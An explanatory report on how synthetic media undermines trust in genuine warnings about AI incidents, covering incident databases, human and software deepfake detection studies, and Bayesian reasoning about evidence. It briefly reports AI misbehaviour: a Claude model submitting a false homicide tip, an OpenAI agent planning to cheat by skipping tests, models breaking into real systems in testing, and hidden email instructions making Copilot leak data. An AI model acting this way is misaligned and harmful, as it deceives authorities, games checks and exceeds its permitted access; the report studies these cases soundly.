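# How synthetic media can weaken trust in genuine warnings about AI incidents

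## What a warning about an AI incident is and the two ways it can fail

Cheap software can now produce video, speech, photographs, documents and first-person testimony that many people take for genuine. In recent years, companies, courts and newspapers have also published more and more reports that AI systems have done harm. People have to judge these reports partly on their evidence, most of which AI tools can forge. They may therefore disbelieve a true report, or spend money and effort responding to an invented one. Doubt about AI incidents also has older causes, such as missing documents or existing distrust of a company, and it takes care to distinguish these from doubt caused by AI forgeries.

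*Synthetic media* is video, audio, images or text that AI has made or altered, such as forged identity documents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Generated Fake IDs Bypass Crypto Exchange KYC Checks* reports that an online service named OnlyFake made counterfeit driving licences and passports that got past the identity checks of several cryptocurrency exchanges.

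A *deepfake* is synthetic video, audio or imagery that passes for a recording of a real person or event. In December 2025, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster, England, spread on social media after a minor earthquake. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains for safety checks, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use the word only for material that deceptively depicts or impersonates a real person, which would exclude the bridge picture.

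An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one from July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

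A *warning* is a report of an AI incident or danger that is meant to make others act. In 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that the company also shared intelligence with partners so that they could build better detection.

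### From the event to the public

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News (2026) in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company published its own account on 9 October, and the Associated Press reported the story the next day. For most of that time, only Anthropic was in a position to explain the tip.

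Many AI incidents never lead to a public warning. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from a harm to a public record as a funnel. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and then recognise that an AI system played a part in it. A record has to exist, survive and reach someone willing to report it. The process can fail at any of these points without anyone disbelieving a report, so a missing warning is poor evidence of public scepticism.

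What the public can check depends partly on who publishes the warning. A company has the fullest records but also a reputation to protect. Victims and their families often go to court; in November 2026 the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database concerned claims that Google's chatbot had helped a student in North Carolina plan suicide. Outside researchers sometimes find a fault and tell the manufacturer first. Employees may have seen internal documents but can face serious consequences for publishing them. Reporters depend on what these people give them. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) expected forgeries to make that dependence more uncomfortable, because a newsroom that fears a fake may withhold or delay genuine footage of a disturbing event. Doubt can therefore stop a warning before the public has a chance to assess it.

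Then others repeat the report. Anderson's story ran in the *Winnipeg Free Press*, and *Fortune* carried the same wire copy as Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anyone who read both versions had read the same reporting twice. Repetition like this brings a warning to more people but doesn't corroborate it, because corroboration must come from a source that does not depend on the first one. The Philadelphia police's statement was stronger support because the tip had been submitted to their own website, where they could look for it. Similarly, Anthropic itself reported the break-ins described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), but the outside organisations whose systems the models had entered could each search their own servers.

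An authority such as a police force, a regulator or a rail operator ultimately decides how to respond to a warning. It often receives a journalist's summary of a company's summary.

### The evidence and its keepers

Computer records would settle most disputes about an AI incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. They need activity logs that record the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, the web pages the agent read, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the times of all these. They also need documents on how the developer built and changed the system, and a description of each tool and what the agent did with it.

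A model's written reasoning can reveal a lot. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, it included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on a piece of software. But it can also mislead, since it does not always match the process that produced the model's answer.

Developers and the businesses that deploy their systems hold nearly all of this. Users have the permissions they granted, their account settings and the software on their own machines. Outsiders rarely see the rest, and Ezell and colleagues give several reasons: logs contain personal information, system documents contain trade secrets, and developers have little incentive to share findings that embarrass them. The records also expire. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Some approved customers had agreements under which it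 kept nothing. The Philadelphia tip came from Anthropic's own testing, but if it had come from an ordinary customer's session under the 30-day rule, the log could have disappeared seven weeks before the police heard of it.

Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data. Microsoft fixed the fault, and public notices described what had happened but left out the logs and reasoning that would have shown why the assistant followed the instructions. In other cases, there are too many records for outsiders to search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that only Anthropic could have done.

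After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic released a transcript of one model's run so that others could build on its analysis. Most warnings offer less than this. Outside experts can use the transcript to study how the model behaved, but they cannot tell from the file alone whether it matches what is on the server. Researchers in this field routinely edit transcripts, and Anthropic's researchers had openly made altered versions of this one as an experiment, to see what the model would do if there were clearer signs that the target was real.

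The evidence that reaches the public tends to be text, a screenshot or a written account, with video mainly when the incident involves a car, a robot or a public statement. Text and screenshots are the easiest evidence to forge. A forger can fake a chat log with a text editor, while a convincing fake video requires a model that gets faces, light and sound right. AI mostly makes fake text more fluent and lets forgers produce more of it. Text has no shadows or lip movements for an examiner to inspect, and a screenshot of a chat shows only what was on the screen, which the user can change before taking the picture. Studies of whether people can spot fake faces therefore cover only part of the problem.

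An invented log from a private server also has no public original to compare it with, a check that has helped expose many faked pictures. In 2018, someone altered an image of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the United States Constitution. *Deep Fakes* explains that fact-checkers could expose it quickly partly because the genuine image, in which she tore up a shooting target, was already in wide circulation.

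### How two databases record incidents

Much of what researchers know about AI incidents comes from two public collections, and both depend mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit stories they come across. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Human editors check whether each source describes a specific event, whether an AI system helped cause it, and whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed. Near harm counts when something outside the system prevented the damage, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a fraudster who used a cloned voice.

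The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events, and language models sort the events about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter and write the summaries (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). At the time of the same count, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) classify near misses as hazards in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, so the interrupted bank transfer would be a hazard in the OECD's monitor but an incident in the other collection.

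Neither collection investigates whether an event took place. The OECD states that it "does not independently verify" the articles, and Atherton and McGregor describe their database as a record of publicly documented allegations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats some uncertainty as unavoidable when third-party reports are incomplete. Laws requiring companies to report incidents are still narrow, so no official register provides this verification.

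This is why so many entries are worded cautiously. Under the editors' rules, "reportedly", "allegedly" and "purportedly" mark a claim that rests on a source's word or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event, or a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the editors state that as fact. Readers can learn from these words whose claim it is, but very little about how likely it is to be true. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Claude Code espionage has "Reportedly" in its title and 34 reports attached, but these can't count as separate confirmations because Anthropic kept the technical details to itself. The US Treasury had sanctioned a Russian organisation over deepfakes and disinformation aimed at American candidates in 2024, yet the entry naming that organisation, listed under *Unknown generative AI tools*, still has "Allegedly" in its title.

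Automatic sorting handles doubt less well. The monitor's summary of the Lancaster case states as fact that the bridge picture was AI-generated, but its note on one of the articles mentions only a suspicion. The models also classed a Yahoo page as an AI incident but a BBC story with the same headline as background, on the ground that AI had only helped to analyse the hoax.

A fabricated report could enter either collection if enough of the press believed it. If later reporting undermines a record, for example by exposing a forged forensic report, the human editors' procedure is to pause or revise the record, and they may remove it. The monitor attaches articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a debunking in the second week may never be added to the original entry.

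### Believing a fake and dismissing the truth

*False acceptance* is taking a fabricated item or report for genuine. By the monitor's account, the Lancaster picture led to a false acceptance, though a careful operator would also stop trains to inspect a bridge if it only half believed the picture. *False rejection* is taking a genuine item or report for fabricated. In a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, the victim's family cited a 2016 recording in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, praised the safety of its self-driving software. Tesla's lawyers invited the court to falsely reject the recording by answering that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. Michigan Public's *People are trying to claim real videos are deepfakes* reports that the judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify.

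People are more likely to discover that they believed a false warning than that they dismissed a true one. A rail operator that believes a fake picture of a collapsed bridge sends an inspector, who finds the bridge standing. People who dismiss a true warning have no reason to look further, and the logs that would show their mistake may be deleted in the meantime. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to understate how often people dismiss true warnings.

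A report can also be true when the evidence presented with it is fake. Suppose somebody illustrates a true account of an accident with a synthetic picture. Readers would be right to call the picture fake, but rejecting the account because of it would be a false rejection. Withholding judgement is different. Several of the security specialists who doubted Anthropic's espionage report complained that it contained no technical traces for others to search for, a complaint they could have made before deepfakes existed.

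Some people benefit from false rejection. Chesney and Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit someone gains by calling genuine evidence fake when the existence of real fakes makes the denial plausible. They posted a draft of their article in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published it in October 2019. They argued that once the public knows how well a machine can imitate a recording, a guilty person can denounce a real one and find listeners ready to agree. They expected the dividend to grow "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so well-meant campaigns against forgery would also help liars. Experimenters have since tested this prediction.

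An honest and careful reader can falsely reject a genuine warning without being misled by a liar. The liar's dividend, by contrast, requires an accused party with something to hide, and in disputes over AI incidents that party may also control the best evidence. For example, a user who has only screenshots of a harmful conversation is easy to accuse of forgery, and the developer holds the log that could show whether the screenshots are real.

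## How well people and software tell fakes from genuine material

Anyone without the developer's logs has to judge a screenshot or recording by how it looks or sounds, or run it through detection software. Researchers have tested both people and software many times, and they usually report the share of items judged correctly. That figure alone is not much use for warnings about AI incidents, because the same score can come from accepting too many fakes or from rejecting too much genuine material.

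### Two error rates behind one figure

Judges with the same overall accuracy can reject very different shares of genuine material. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of genuine and fake items. A judge who accepts 70% of the genuine items and 45% of the fakes is right 62.5% of the time. A more trusting judge who accepts 90% of the genuine items and 65% of the fakes has the same accuracy, as does a more suspicious judge who accepts 45% and 20%. If the items were warnings, the trusting judge would dismiss 10% of the true ones, and the suspicious judge would dismiss 55%.

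Psychologists measure both sensitivity and response bias. *Sensitivity* is how well a judge separates genuine items from fakes, whichever answer the judge leans towards. *Response bias* is the judge's general lean towards answering "genuine" or "fake". Both measures come from signal detection theory, which assumes that each item strikes the judge as more or less real. Impressions of genuine items form one bell curve, and impressions of fakes form another, usually a little lower on the scale. The curves overlap, so the judge has to pick a cut-off that won't separate them cleanly and accept everything above it as genuine. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those centres.

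If G is the share of genuine items that the judge accepts and F is the share of fakes that the judge accepts, then:

d′ = z(G) − z(F)

c = ½ × [z(G) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at 0, larger shares above it and smaller shares below. For the judge who accepts 70% of genuine items and 45% of fakes, z(G) is 0.52 and z(F) is −0.13, which gives a d′ of about 0.65 and a c of about 0.20. A d′ of 0 would mean guessing, and an unbiased judge with a d′ of 2 would get about 84% right, so 0.65 is weak. The positive c means that this judge leans towards answering "genuine".

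If the same judge reads a lot about forgeries and grows warier without getting better at spotting them, d′ stays at 0.65 and only the cut-off moves. A shift that lowers false acceptances from 45% to 26% also raises false rejections from 30% to 50%.

Many studies report a related measure, AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like d′, AUC does not depend on where the judge puts the cut-off.

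### What people manage by eye and ear

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.54%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.87% to 62.10%. That interval includes 50%, so the pooled data cannot rule out that people were guessing, and the d′ values were also consistent with guessing. Accuracy was 62.08% for audio, 57.31% for video, 53.16% for images and 52.00% for text, and all four intervals include 50%. The audio figure is the highest, but it is based on only eight results and its interval runs from 38% to 83%, so it is poor evidence that fake voices are easier to detect. The text figure matters most here, because the evidence for an AI incident is often a chat log or a written account.

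The preprint of the same review, *As good as chance*, limited the search to studies with high-quality deepfakes. But the search ended in October 2024, so even the newest fakes in those studies are more than two years old.

From pooled odds ratios, Diel and colleagues also estimated that people had a 39% chance of catching a fake, which would fit a tendency to judge material genuine. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of still pictures, with 13,197 participants, and found that people judged real faces correctly significantly more often than fake ones. Overall accuracy was 56.1%, which was statistically above chance. The two reviews reach different conclusions about whether people do better than guessing, but their averages are only about half a point apart, and neither would help much with a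 single disputed picture. Accuracy in the face studies also varied with the year of publication and the type of deepfake, so the 56.1% figure averages over several generations of fakes.

In *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 2,203 students rated 200 faces, half of them made with StyleGAN2, a face generator from around 2020. The students accepted 67% of the real faces and 69% of the fakes as genuine, so their sensitivity was close to zero and they mostly leaned towards answering "genuine". Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection of about the same age. They accepted 75% of the genuine clips and 50% of the fakes, which gives a d′ of about 0.67, nearly the same as that of the judge in the worked example.

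The lean towards "genuine" did not appear in a study that used newer fakes and material closer to the evidence for AI incidents. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators from late 2025 and early 2026 each made a counterpart from the description. The researchers told 136 adults without forensic training that some images might be AI-generated, then showed each of them ten real and ten fake images. Participants took 35.8% of the genuine photographs for fakes and 34.6% of the fakes for genuine, a d′ of about 0.76 with almost no bias. People may have grown more suspicious since the earlier studies, or they may judge damaged objects differently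 from faces, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Nearly all the participants who explained their answers wrote in Chinese, so the result may not hold everywhere.

Participants had the most trouble with receipts. They rejected 51.3% of the genuine ones and accepted 29.1% of the fakes. In their written reasons for rejecting genuine receipts, they mentioned creases, warped paper and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on a till receipt. With pictures of damaged electronics, accepting fakes was the more common error: participants accepted 43.1% of the fakes and rejected 31.2% of the genuine pictures. Of the material in the study, receipts are the most like screenshots and internal memos, because readers judge all three largely by their text and layout. Readers who look for flaws in a genuine screenshot will probably find some too.

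Participants were less accurate when they took longer. They were right on 72.0% of their fastest answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% of their slowest, which took about two minutes. Presumably people spend longest on the items they cannot resolve. Their confidence was a better guide to accuracy, which rose to 82% on answers they called completely certain.

In all these experiments people knew they were looking for fakes, unlike when they scroll through a news feed. PsyPost's *experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study in which 34% of people who watched only authentic videos noticed something unusual, compared with 33% of those who unknowingly watched a deepfake. Of the people who were warned, 78.4% still failed to identify the fake, and the warned group chose one of the genuine videos more often than the manipulated one.

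### What training changes

Training and similar help raise average accuracy. Diel and colleagues pooled 15 results on such help and found an accuracy of 65.14%, with an interval from 55.21% to 74.46%. The methods included practice with feedback, advice from an AI detector, and versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's performance on faces. However, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and described the results of such interventions as mixed.

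An average like this can rise because people get better at telling fake from real or because they call more things fake. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately. The test used 80 real faces and 80 made with StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Untrained members of the public caught 31% of the fakes. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell fake from real, was −0.49, which means that the fakes looked more real to them than the real faces did. A different group first spent about five minutes studying examples of typical flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practising with feedback.

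The trained group caught 51% of the fakes, but their d′ was −0.07, no better than guessing. Training had removed both the illusion that fakes look more real and the lean towards "genuine", with c falling from 0.34 to about zero. The group averages imply that false rejections of real faces rose slightly, from roughly 46% to 51%. Super-recognisers, people with exceptional face recognition skills, had a higher d′ without training, at 0.02, and performed above chance with it, at 0.74. The trained super-recognisers caught 64% of the fakes. The gain from training did not differ significantly between super-recognisers and the other participants.

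The method depends on visible flaws. Generators keep improving, so a list of flaws from 2021 may be of little use against a picture from 2026, and people who learned the list may still apply it to genuine pictures.

### How detection software learns, and how it goes out of date

A detector is usually a neural network that engineers train on many examples labelled genuine or fake. The network gives each picture, video frame or stretch of audio a score from 0 to 1. Training adjusts its internal settings until most fakes score near 1 and most genuine items near 0. For a video, the detector may score each frame separately and take the median. The user then needs a cut-off, often 0.5, and counts any item that scores above it as fake.

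A neural network trained to detect fakes learns whatever features separate the fake examples from the genuine ones. These can be traces that one particular generator leaves in the pixels, but they can also be differences in noise, colour or compression that have nothing to do with forgery.

Such a detector can be very accurate on familiar material. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues ran one on the StyleGAN2 faces that their students had failed to tell from real ones, and it classified 97% of the real faces and 97% of the fakes correctly. They then tried FaceForensics, a video detector, on clips from a collection not used to train it. It labeled most of the clips fake, including 83% of the fakes and 86% of the genuine ones. A seller could truthfully advertise the 83% detection rate without mentioning the false alarms.

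Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, show that a detector's results depend closely on its training videos. They trained three versions of one detector, Capsule, each on a different collection of videos, and tested them on clips from DF40, the newest collection. The versions trained on the two older collections, from 2019 and 2020, scored 56%, while the version trained on DF40's training videos scored 88%. On home recordings unlike any of the collections, the three versions scored between 49% and 55%.

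Compression can also remove the traces a detector needs, because it shrinks a file by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice. Social networks and messaging apps re-encode uploads, so a clip that moves between them is compressed several times. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak (2025) of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, describe how recording quality affected detection in real cases. A suspected AI video that purported to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was of such poor quality that detection tools were useless. Loud music hid the relevant traces in a recording said to be of the president of Georgia, and the speakers talked over each other in an alleged phone call between an Indian politician and a YouTube personality. When a recording mixes genuine and fake voices, a detector may also label all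 of it genuine or all of it fake. Tools worked well on a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president, who appeared to speak straight to the camera with clear sound and no background noise.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on material that users of social media and a detection platform had come across in 2024. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts, and according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), none reached 90% accuracy.

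Many freely available audio detectors still depend on old examples. Most of them train on ASVspoof 2019, a collection whose fake voices came from systems built in 2018 or earlier. Modern cloning tools work differently and need only a short sample of someone's speech. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 47.63% and 62.89% on a benchmark run by the company Podonos. Guessing would give about 50%, and one of the nine labelled every clip fake. The paper promotes a commercial detector, so the people who wrote it have an interest in making the free ones look bad, but they did not run the benchmark.

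Video detectors also struggle with new generators. *DF26* (2026) tested detectors on videos made with open-source models and with commercial systems used in March 2026. Most detectors that performed well on an established benchmark did worse on these videos. The videos were not hard to make. One open-source model took about three minutes per video on a single data-centre chip, and the slowest took about 33 minutes.

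Outdated detectors can also err towards accepting fakes as genuine. Tan and colleagues ran three image detectors, published between 2020 and 2023, on their evidence photographs. Each accepted at least 97.5% of the genuine photographs, but they caught only 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the 1,200 fakes. FaceForensics had made the opposite error, rejecting nearly everything on unfamiliar clips. A newsroom therefore cannot know which way an old detector will fail on a new kind of file without first testing it on similar files of known origin.

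### People and detectors on the same videos

In early 2025 an American judge asked Postiglione and colleagues for a deepfake of himself chopping wood. He sent them a real video, and they replaced his face with the faces of two people who had consented. Detection algorithms failed to classify the resulting videos correctly. The camera had moved and zoomed, and his face was often small and was partly hidden when he raised the axe. Phone footage of real events often looks like this, while the videos in standard tests tend to show well-lit people facing the camera.

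The researchers then compared people and detectors on both kinds of footage. One set contained 1,000 videos from DF40, a mix of YouTube material and fakes made mostly with methods published between 2019 and 2023. For the other set, 100 volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers made fakes by swapping faces with FaceFusion, a free program. Half the videos in each set were genuine. A hundred people judged each set, 60 videos per person, and the researchers ran 95 trained detectors on every video in both sets.

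On the DF40 videos, the average person was right 74.3% of the time and the average detector 61.0%. On the home recordings, people were right 78.4% of the time and detectors 53.7%. People's scores were much higher than the 55% in Diel and colleagues' review, perhaps because face swaps on moving footage give viewers more to notice than a good still image does. The fakes included no scenes that a 2026 video generator had made from a written description, so the results may not apply to those.

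Combining several people's answers greatly improved accuracy. About six people rated each video. An average of their ratings, with more weight given to people who had done well on other videos, was 89.0% accurate on DF40 and 92.8% accurate on the home recordings. Combining all 95 detectors in the same way gave 86.9% on DF40 and 60.7% on the home recordings. Combining people and detectors gave 94.1% on DF40, better than either alone, but 92.4% on the home recordings, no better than people alone.

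Averaging people's scores with detectors' scores did remove the worst mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues counted an error as severe if a combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was more than 0.7 away from the truth. Across the two sets of videos, the people's combined scores had 27 severe errors, and in 22 of them people had taken a fake for genuine. The detectors' combined scores had eight, all on genuine videos that they rejected as fake. People and detectors never made a severe error on the same video, so averaging their scores left none. The counts are small, but they matter for warnings. If a bystander films a delivery robot injuring someone, the recording will look more like the home videos than the YouTube ones, and the detectors' most confident mistakes on home videos were to reject genuine footage.

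Most newsrooms could have six people judge a clip independently. Weighting their judgments is harder to copy because it requires a record of how well each person judged videos of known origin.

### Chatbots as checkers

Many people now ask a chatbot whether an image is real. Tan and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) on all 1,400 of their images. None rejected any genuine photographs, but on average they accepted 56% of the fakes. That rate depended heavily on which generator had made the image.

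| Image generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by chatbots (average of four) | Fakes caught by the best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

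The chatbots' problem was mainly response bias. When the researchers ranked the images by the chatbots' confidence ratings instead of using their final verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash rated a fake as more likely to be synthetic than a genuine photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Three of the four models had better sensitivity than the human participants, but they called an image synthetic only on very strong evidence. This bias lowers the risk that a true warning will be dismissed as fake, but it makes a "looks real" verdict nearly useless for catching an invented one, because the models usually said the same of the best fakes.

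The models were also least accurate when they expressed the most confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at the fifth of seven confidence levels and 29% of the time at the top level. Part of this comes from the test itself, since six of every seven images were fake and a model that tended to answer "real" was bound to score badly. The models' explanations were no better a guide to whether an answer was right. In 96% of the cases where GPT-5.1 answered "real", it gave stock reasons such as natural textures or the absence of visible AI traces. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A human participant judged it fake because nobody would serve that, but all four chatbots judged it real with high confidence.

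Agreement from a second chatbot is weak corroboration because chatbots tend to miss the same fakes. All four models tested missed the same fake in 38.8% of cases, compared with about 10% expected for independent judges with the same average skill. People's mistakes overlapped much less with the chatbots', although most people and most chatbots were both wrong on 15.2% of the images. Newer chatbots and image generators have come out since this test.

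Outside the laboratory, chatbots also reject genuine material. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called genuine Metropolitan Police footage from London misleading and accepted a fake image relating to the Bondi Beach shooting in Sydney. The four models in the photograph test never rejected genuine pictures, but their task was probably different. Tan and colleagues asked them only whether a picture came from a camera. Users of a social network want to know whether a post is true, so a chatbot has to work out when and where somebody filmed the clip, often from what other people have written about it.

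Tests of that broader task have given mixed results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple models gave it misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published its findings. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a better result from a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and they repeated falsehoods uncritically less often than search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. When a government has been pushing a story for some time, a chatbot can often find published rebuttals. In the first hours after a report of an AI incident, it may find only the disputed screenshot and people's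 guesses about it.

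## What a growing share of fakes does to the value of genuine evidence

Experiments on fakes measure how often a judge accepts genuine items and how often the same judge accepts fakes. But a person who has just read a warning that looks genuine needs to know how likely it is to be genuine. That depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all items or reports in circulation that are genuine. When the base rate falls, genuine evidence becomes less convincing even if nobody gets worse at spotting fakes.

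### When a report looks genuine

Suppose the judge from the worked example, who accepts 70% of genuine items and 45% of fakes, reads 1,000 reports. If 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, the judge accepts 630 genuine reports and 45 fakes, so about 93% of the accepted reports are genuine. If 500 are genuine, the judge accepts 350 genuine reports and 225 fakes, and that share drops to 61%. If 100 are genuine, the judge accepts 70 genuine reports and 405 fakes, and the share drops to 15%.

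Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers. If b is the base rate, and G and F are again the shares of genuine items and fakes that the judge accepts, then:

P(genuine, given that the judge accepts it) = bG / [bG + (1 − b)F]

The rule is easier to use with odds. Once the judge has accepted a report, the odds that it is genuine are the earlier odds multiplied by G/F, the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 0.70/0.45, or about 1.56, so odds of nine to one become fourteen to one, a probability of 93%.

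With a ratio of 1.56, the judge's approval raises the probability that a report is genuine by only three percentage points when the base rate is 90%, 11 points when it is 50% and five points when it is 10%, so most of the reader's confidence comes from the base rate. A much better judge, who accepts 84% of genuine reports and 16% of fakes, has a ratio of 5.25. But when only one report in ten is genuine, just 37% of the reports this judge accepts are genuine.

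### When a report looks fake

The first judge rejects 30% of genuine reports and 55% of fakes. If 900 of the 1,000 reports are genuine, the judge rejects 270 genuine reports and 55 fakes, so about 83% of the rejected reports are genuine. This happens even though the judge is more likely to reject a fake than a genuine report, because there are nine times as many genuine reports. That share falls to 35% when half the reports are genuine and to 6% when one in ten is.

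General suspicion makes this worse where most reports are true. Suppose the judge becomes warier, as in the earlier example, and now accepts 50% of genuine reports and 26% of fakes. If 900 of the 1,000 reports are genuine, the warier judge catches 19 more fakes but rejects 180 more true reports. Of the reports this judge still accepts, 94.5% are genuine, up only slightly from 93.3%. If only 100 are genuine, the same change catches 171 more fakes and loses 20 true reports. So if a reader takes the suspicion that makes sense on a feed full of forgeries and applies it to a reliable source, most of the additional reports they reject will be true.

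The original judge's verdict determines whether a report is more likely to be genuine or fake only when between about 39% and 65% of reports are genuine. Above that range, a report is probably genuine whatever the judge decides, and below it, a report is probably fake.

In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) considers how the International Criminal Court should handle the objection that a piece of evidence "could be fake". Dashti proposes that anyone who wants the judges to examine an item more closely should have to give a concrete reason for doubting that particular item, but not have to prove it false. Bayes' rule supports asking for a specific reason. The base rate already accounts for the existence of fakes, so a reader who also holds that fact against each item counts it twice. But shadows that don't match a video's claimed filming time are new evidence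 that the video may be fake.

### What a second source adds

The best new evidence usually comes from someone who did not rely on the first report, such as the Philadelphia police, who could check their own website. Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation in that position confirms 80% of true reports and, through error or dishonesty, 5% of invented ones. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 16, about ten times the ratio for the judge's inspection of the report.

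| Share of reports that are genuine | Chance that a report is genuine if the judge accepts it | Chance if the judge rejects it | Chance if the judge accepts it and an independent source confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 61% | 35% | 96% |
| 10% | 15% | 6% | 73% |

Even when nine reports in ten are invented, one confirmation of this kind makes a report that looks genuine more likely true than false.

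Reprints of a news agency's story have a likelihood ratio of 1, because newspapers would have carried it whether it was true or invented. Any number of them leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of a witness who only describes a clip that everyone has already seen. Sources can also be partly dependent, like the chatbots that tended to miss the same fakes. A second source then adds some evidence, but less than it appears to.

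If the second source looks and finds nothing, that is evidence that the report is fake. With a base rate of 50%, a failure to confirm lowers the chance that an accepted report is genuine from 61% to 25%. But the drop is this large only if the source would probably have confirmed a genuine report. If the logs have expired and the organisation can now confirm only 10% of true reports, its failure lowers the chance only to about 60%. Companies routinely delete logs, so a lack of confirmation is often weak evidence that a warning about an AI system is false.

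Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, measured the value of agreement between detectors by running three freely available ones on 2,000 images made with an OpenAI generator and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Counting an image as fake if at least one detector flagged it caught 95.7% of the fakes but also misclassified 20.7% of the genuine photographs. Requiring flags from at least two detectors caught 69.5% of the fakes and misclassified only 1.7% of the photographs.

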